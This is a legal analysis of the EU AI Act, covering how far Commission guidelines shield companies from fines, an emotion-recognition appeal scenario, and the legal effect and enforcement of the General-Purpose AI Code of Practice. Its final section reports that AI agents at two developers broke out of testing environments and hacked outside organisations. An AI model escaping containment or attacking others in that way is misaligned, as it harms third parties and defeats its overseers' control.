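### Does following the guidelines protect a company from a fine?

A company that follows a mistaken guideline can still infringe the Act. When the Court of Justice interprets a provision, its interpretation normally applies from the date the provision took effect, so the company's practice was unlawful all along. Its reliance on the guidelines can then count in its favour only when the penalty is decided.

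*Schenker* (Case C-681/11, 2013) sets a strict standard for companies that wrongly believe their conduct is legal. Austrian freight forwarders had agreed prices for years. A law firm had advised them that this was lawful, and the Austrian Cartel Court had classed the arrangement as a minor cartel under national law. The Court of Justice held that neither the advice nor the decision protected the companies from a fine under EU competition law. They could be fined because they could not have been unaware that their conduct restricted competition, even if they thought it was legal.

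The judgment leaves one exception, which is that an authority may not impose a fine where this would breach a general principle of EU law, such as the protection of legitimate expectations. To rely on legitimate expectations, a company needs precise assurances from the competent authority. The lawyers could not give such assurances because they were not an authority, and national authorities could not give them because they had no power to declare that an agreement complied with the EU rules.

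Commission guidelines support a company's case better than a lawyer's letter does, because the Commission has a statutory task of explaining the Act. But they are general, and the Commission warns in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company whose practice matches a specific example has a much better case than one that relies on a broad principle. Its case is also better against the AI Office than against a national authority, since the Commission would be punishing conduct it had itself described as lawful. Even a precise assurance does not help if it contradicts an unambiguous provision of EU law.

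Two further arguments do not depend on an assurance. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (Case C-807/21, 2023), the Court held that authorities can fine a company under the General Data Protection Regulation only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Both that regulation and Article 99(7) of the AI Act list fault among the factors for deciding on a fine. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, a company that carefully followed a Commission example can argue that it was not negligent. The other argument comes from *Dansk Rørindustri*, where the Court accepted that a new interpretation of an offence cannot justify a penalty if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Contrary guidelines would be evidence that the interpretation was unforeseeable, though the Court looked mainly to earlier case law.

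A company that follows the guidelines can still be fined, but it has a serious argument against a fine and a good argument for a lower one.

### An employer's appeal

Suppose a call-centre company buys an AI system to detect anger in employees' voices and uses the results only for coaching. The national authority fines the company under Article 5(1)(f), and the company appeals. That provision, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace "except where the use of the system is intended for medical or safety reasons". The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

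The appeal goes to a national court, because the employer only uses the system and has no connection with its developer. The court starts with the Act. On its wording alone, the authority should win, because the system infers emotions from voices at work and coaching is neither a medical nor a safety reason.

The court then turns to the guidelines, which help both sides. The Commission's examples of prohibited practices include call centres that track their employees' anger. But according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines allow such tools for personal training if the employer does not share the data with human resources staff. If the company's managers used the results in appraisals, this exception does not help the company, and the appeal probably fails. If they never saw the results, the court has to decide whether the Commission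 was right to allow an exception that is not in the Act.

The authority has the better argument on the text, because the legislature wrote two exceptions and could have added training as a third. The purpose of the prohibition gives some support to an exception for training. The Bundesnetzagentur says the prohibition is meant to address the imbalance of power at work, and an employer that never sees the results can hardly use them against anyone. Under the minimal reading of *Grimaldi*, the court may still accept the authority's argument, provided that it explains why it rejects the Commission's view.

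A court that is unsure whether Article 5(1)(f) covers coaching of this kind can ask the Court of Justice. A court of last instance would normally have to ask, since it could hardly call the answer obvious when the Commission and the national authority disagree. This duty arises from doubt about what the Act means, so the court need not decide whether *CILFIT* also applies to soft law.

The national court could also ask whether the passage in the guidelines is valid, since *FBF* allows such questions about non-binding acts. That would rarely be necessary, because an answer on the meaning of Article 5(1)(f) would decide whether the company broke the law. The question would be useful if the national court intended to disregard the passage because the Commission had exceeded its powers.

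If the Court of Justice agrees with the Commission, the national court annuls the fine. If the Court of Justice agrees with the authority, the finding of infringement stands, but the national court still has to decide on the penalty. The company had followed a specific example and kept the results from its managers, and no court had yet ruled that the Commission was wrong. Those facts would support a large reduction in the fine, and perhaps no fine at all.

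The guidelines can also work against employees. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* notes that they limit the prohibition to biometric data, such as voices and facial expressions, although the text of Article 5(1)(f) does not. An employer that looks for anger only in the text of chat messages could therefore cite the guidelines in its defence. An employee who wanted the authority to act would have to persuade a court that the Commission had read the prohibition too narrowly, and the court could also refer that question to the Court of Justice.

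## What legal effect does the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have?

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, whereas the Commission writes the guidelines on the AI Act. The Grimaldi duty is therefore harder to apply to the Code, because the Court of Justice created that duty for acts of an EU institution. But the Code can matter more than the guidelines to the companies that sign it, because the Act lets them use it to show that they comply.

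### Who wrote the Code, and who signed it

The AI Office appointed thirteen experts to lead the drafting, which began in July 2024. The European Commission reports that over 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part, and that the experts reviewed more than 1,600 written submissions. The code missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, as the European Parliament's research service noted (EPRS, 2025). The Commission published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the obligations it covers began to apply.

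The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose AI model and correspond to Article 53 of the Act. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few providers whose models present systemic risk, which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 55, these providers must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

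The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* gave a higher figure when the first list appeared. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of international affairs, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Mondaq that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

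### What a signatory gains

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the obligations it covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

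Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, whereas following the Code gives it only evidence in its favour. For example, if the AI Office doubts the safety testing of a provider that followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Office has to prove that the provider broke the Act anyway. If the provider followed the Code instead, the Office may find that evidence insufficient. The Code's objectives, as set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Mondaq and *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, a commentary from the drafting period, both describe a presumption for signatories, but Articles 53(4) and 55(2) use that word only for harmonised standards.

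The AI Office may still treat a signatory almost as favourably as if it had a presumption of conformity. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. It expects other providers to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. These providers may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission has published these statements about its own conduct, so a signatory could try to hold it to them through the self-binding effect.

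The Code can also affect the size of a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* says this could lower fines, but that signatories may also pay more for breaking their commitments. The wording allows both outcomes: a provider that kept its commitments but still infringed the Act has a good case for a reduction, while one that signed the Code and then ignored it has a weak one.

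### The power the Commission gave up

Before the Digital Omnibus, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The AI Act never defined the term. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* offered two interpretations. General validity might have made the Code binding on every provider, much as the German state can extend a collective labour agreement to employers that did not negotiate it. Or it might only have confirmed that the Code was valid across the EU, as with codes of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation.

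Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 removed the power to approve codes by implementing act, so the question no longer matters for the Code. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new Article 56(6), under which the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the reason for the change, which is that codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, so such approval is not strictly necessary.

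The Code had already passed an adequacy assessment under the old procedure. The Commission gave a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports, and the Board made its own assessment. The amendment changed who is responsible for the assessment, but that is not an obvious reason to treat the earlier one as lapsed. According to recital 41, providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate pursuant to Article 56(6)", and the Code was assessed under that provision in 2025.

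Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still require providers that neither adhere to an "approved code of practice" nor comply with a harmonised standard to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, even though there is no longer any procedure for approving a code. A literal reading would put signatories in the same position as Meta, because no code can be approved. It would also defeat the first sentence of each paragraph, which allows providers to rely on codes.

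The sensible reading is that "approved" now means "assessed as adequate". A recital cannot change the operative text of a regulation, but it can help to interpret an ambiguous word, and recital 41 clearly supports this reading. The recital refers to Article 54(2), which deals with the representatives of providers from outside the EU, but this must be an error for Article 55(2).

On this reading, if the Commission later found the Code inadequate, signatories would have to show compliance in another way, even if they had kept every commitment. The Commission could also then adopt common rules by implementing act under Article 56(9), which allows this if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office considers the code inadequate. Neither ground applies at present, because the experts finished the Code in time and the Commission found it adequate.

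The date in Article 56(9) applies only to the first ground, so a negative assessment in a later year should be enough for the second. Article 56(9) still mentions an assessment by the AI Office, although Article 56(6) now assigns it to the Commission, but this doesn't matter because Article 3(47) equates the two.

| Text | Who produces it | Effect for providers |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice assessed as adequate | Independent experts, with an assessment by the Commission | Signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance |
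| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity for those that follow it |
| Common rules under Article 56(9) | Commission, by implementing act | Binding on all providers they cover |

The Commission can therefore no longer turn a good code into binding law, but it can replace an inadequate one with binding rules.

### Does the Grimaldi duty apply to the Code?

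One argument for applying the duty to the Code is that the duty applies in particular to recommendations that clarify other provisions, and the Code clarifies Articles 53 and 55, which are short and general. The Code also has a firmer basis in legislation than most soft law, since the Act provides for codes, specifies what they should cover and gives providers a reason to follow them.

Supporters can also draw an analogy with harmonised standards. Lawyers usually cite *James Elliott* (Case C-613/14, 2016) as authority that such a standard is part of EU law and that the Court can interpret it, even though a private body wrote it. The Commission requests these standards and publishes references to them in the Official Journal. It played at least as large a part in the Code, because its AI Office chose the drafters and the Commission published an assessment of the result.

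People already read the Code much as they would legislation. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October by the European Commission's digital department, interprets one of the Code's commitments by its wording, context and purpose, and applies general principles of EU law such as proportionality. This is weak evidence that the Code has legal status, because lawyers interpret contracts in similar ways.

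The main argument against the duty is that no EU institution adopted the Code. Even for the Commission's own guidance, the case law is divided between *Baltlanta* and *Kreussler*. Opponents can compare the Code with the customs committee's conclusions in *Friesland Coberco* (Case C-11/05, 2006), a case lawyers cite for the Court's refusal to rule on the validity of those conclusions. If the Court could not rule on the Code's validity either, a duty to consider it would be awkward, because judges would have to take account of a text that the Court could not declare invalid. In *FBF*, the Court could at least examine the banking guidelines.

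The analogy with standards is also incomplete, because complying with a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal presumption of conformity and, under recital 41, codes do not have that effect.

The arguments against are stronger for the Code itself, but they do not apply to the Commission's adequacy assessment, which is a published act of an institution and explains how the Code relates to a binding regulation. A party could argue, by analogy with *Baltlanta*, that a national court must consider the assessment. The court would then have to give reasons if it thought the Code fell short of what Article 53 requires. *Kreussler* is the better guide to the meaning of individual measures in the Code, and the court may use those measures if they help.

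### Policy choices in a voluntary text

Critics object that the Code settles policy questions while being presented as voluntary. The copyright chapter is a good example. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rightsholders who reserve their works from text and data mining. The experts turned this into specific commitments. Signatories must obey robots.txt (a file specifying what crawlers may visit on a website), respect paywalls, exclude sites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent infringers, and handle complaints from rightsholders.

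The safety chapter is similarly detailed. Under Measure 8.1, a provider must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Article 55 mentions none of these roles. They may well be good practice, but someone other than the Parliament or the Council decided to include them in the Code.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, which discusses the second draft, raises the concern that companies have less reason to volunteer for commitments beyond the legal minimum if the AI Office enforces them like legal duties. The industry group CCIA complained about the final version too, saying that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice*, 2025).

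The Commission replies that "the Code does not impose obligations" and only helps providers to meet those they already have. This is formally correct. Meta has broken no law by refusing to sign, and signatories can withdraw at any time. This position also means that the Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for breaking a commitment. It has to show that the company infringed the Act before the broken commitment counts towards the fine.

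It is less convincing as a description of how the Code works in practice. A provider that has to explain its measures by comparing them with the Code is using the Code as a benchmark, whether or not it signed. Removing general validity means that the Code will not become law by implementing act, but it does not stop the AI Office from using the Code as a benchmark.

### Where a national court might meet the Code

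Only the Commission enforces the obligations of model providers, and companies challenge its decisions in the General Court. A dispute about whether OpenAI or Mistral has complied with Article 53 would therefore not normally reach a national court, where the Grimaldi duty applies. The Code is more likely to come before a national judge as evidence in a private lawsuit about something else.

Such a dispute is most likely to arise over copyright. Suppose a news publisher forbids AI training in its website's terms of use but does not block crawlers in robots.txt. A signatory to the Code copies the articles for training, and the publisher sues. EU law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". The signatory points out that it followed the Code and checked robots.txt.

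That defence should fail if it is the only one. Peukert and Castets-Renard state that following the Code does not amount to compliance with copyright law, and they leave the interpretation of that law to national courts and the Court of Justice. The Code's copyright chapter also preserves the right to reserve works in any appropriate manner. The judge therefore has to decide whether the terms of use were a valid reservation under the copyright directive, and the Code's preference for robots.txt does not settle that question.

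The Code would be more useful to a publisher that did use robots.txt and found that a crawler had ignored it. The publisher could cite the Code to show that developers can follow such instructions and that major ones have promised to. The evidence for other ways of opting out may improve. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) describes a consultation on which machine-readable protocols signatories should respect, and a list of recognised protocols would help a court decide whether a particular opt-out was appropriate.

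In an unfair competition case, the judge may have to consider the Code because of what the provider told its customers. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. Advertising adherence to a code and then breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in it can also be misleading, if this is likely to affect consumers' decisions. If the Code of Practice counts as a code of conduct under the directive, a provider that advertised its signature could face a claim for breaking such commitments. The claim would be based on consumer law, so the judge would not need *Grimaldi* to consider the Code.

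Product liability suits under the new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, are further off because it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the Directive, courts presume a product defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. The Code is not mandatory, so departing from it does not by itself establish the presumption. A claimant could still use the Code as evidence of the safety that people are entitled to expect, especially if the provider had signed it. A provider that followed the Code could cite that in its defence, but the court could still find the product defective.

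### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office promised that, for the first year after the obligations took effect, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

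The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to have worked out whether their models were covered, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative where necessary. It also expected them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this account comes from someone close to the process, but on one side of it.

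A provider that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 53 and, where relevant, Article 55 of the AI Act, but it does not have to follow the Code's chapters. It can comply by a method that the Code's experts never considered, provided that it can persuade the Commission that the method is adequate.

The first test of these powers may involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at the two companies broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any, and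 a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was still assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 55, however, requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*. The Commission could argue that an agent that attacks outside companies over the internet is operating outside the laboratory, or that the incidents reveal poor risk assessment for models already on sale.

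The Code cannot settle this disagreement. If the Act does not apply to the tests, a signatory's promise to manage risks during development does not empower the Commission to fine it. If the Act does apply, the companies can point to the Code's measures they followed, and the Commission can compare what they did with what they promised. If the Commission imposes a fine, the General Court would review the decision and might have to decide how much weight to give a signatory's adherence to the Code.
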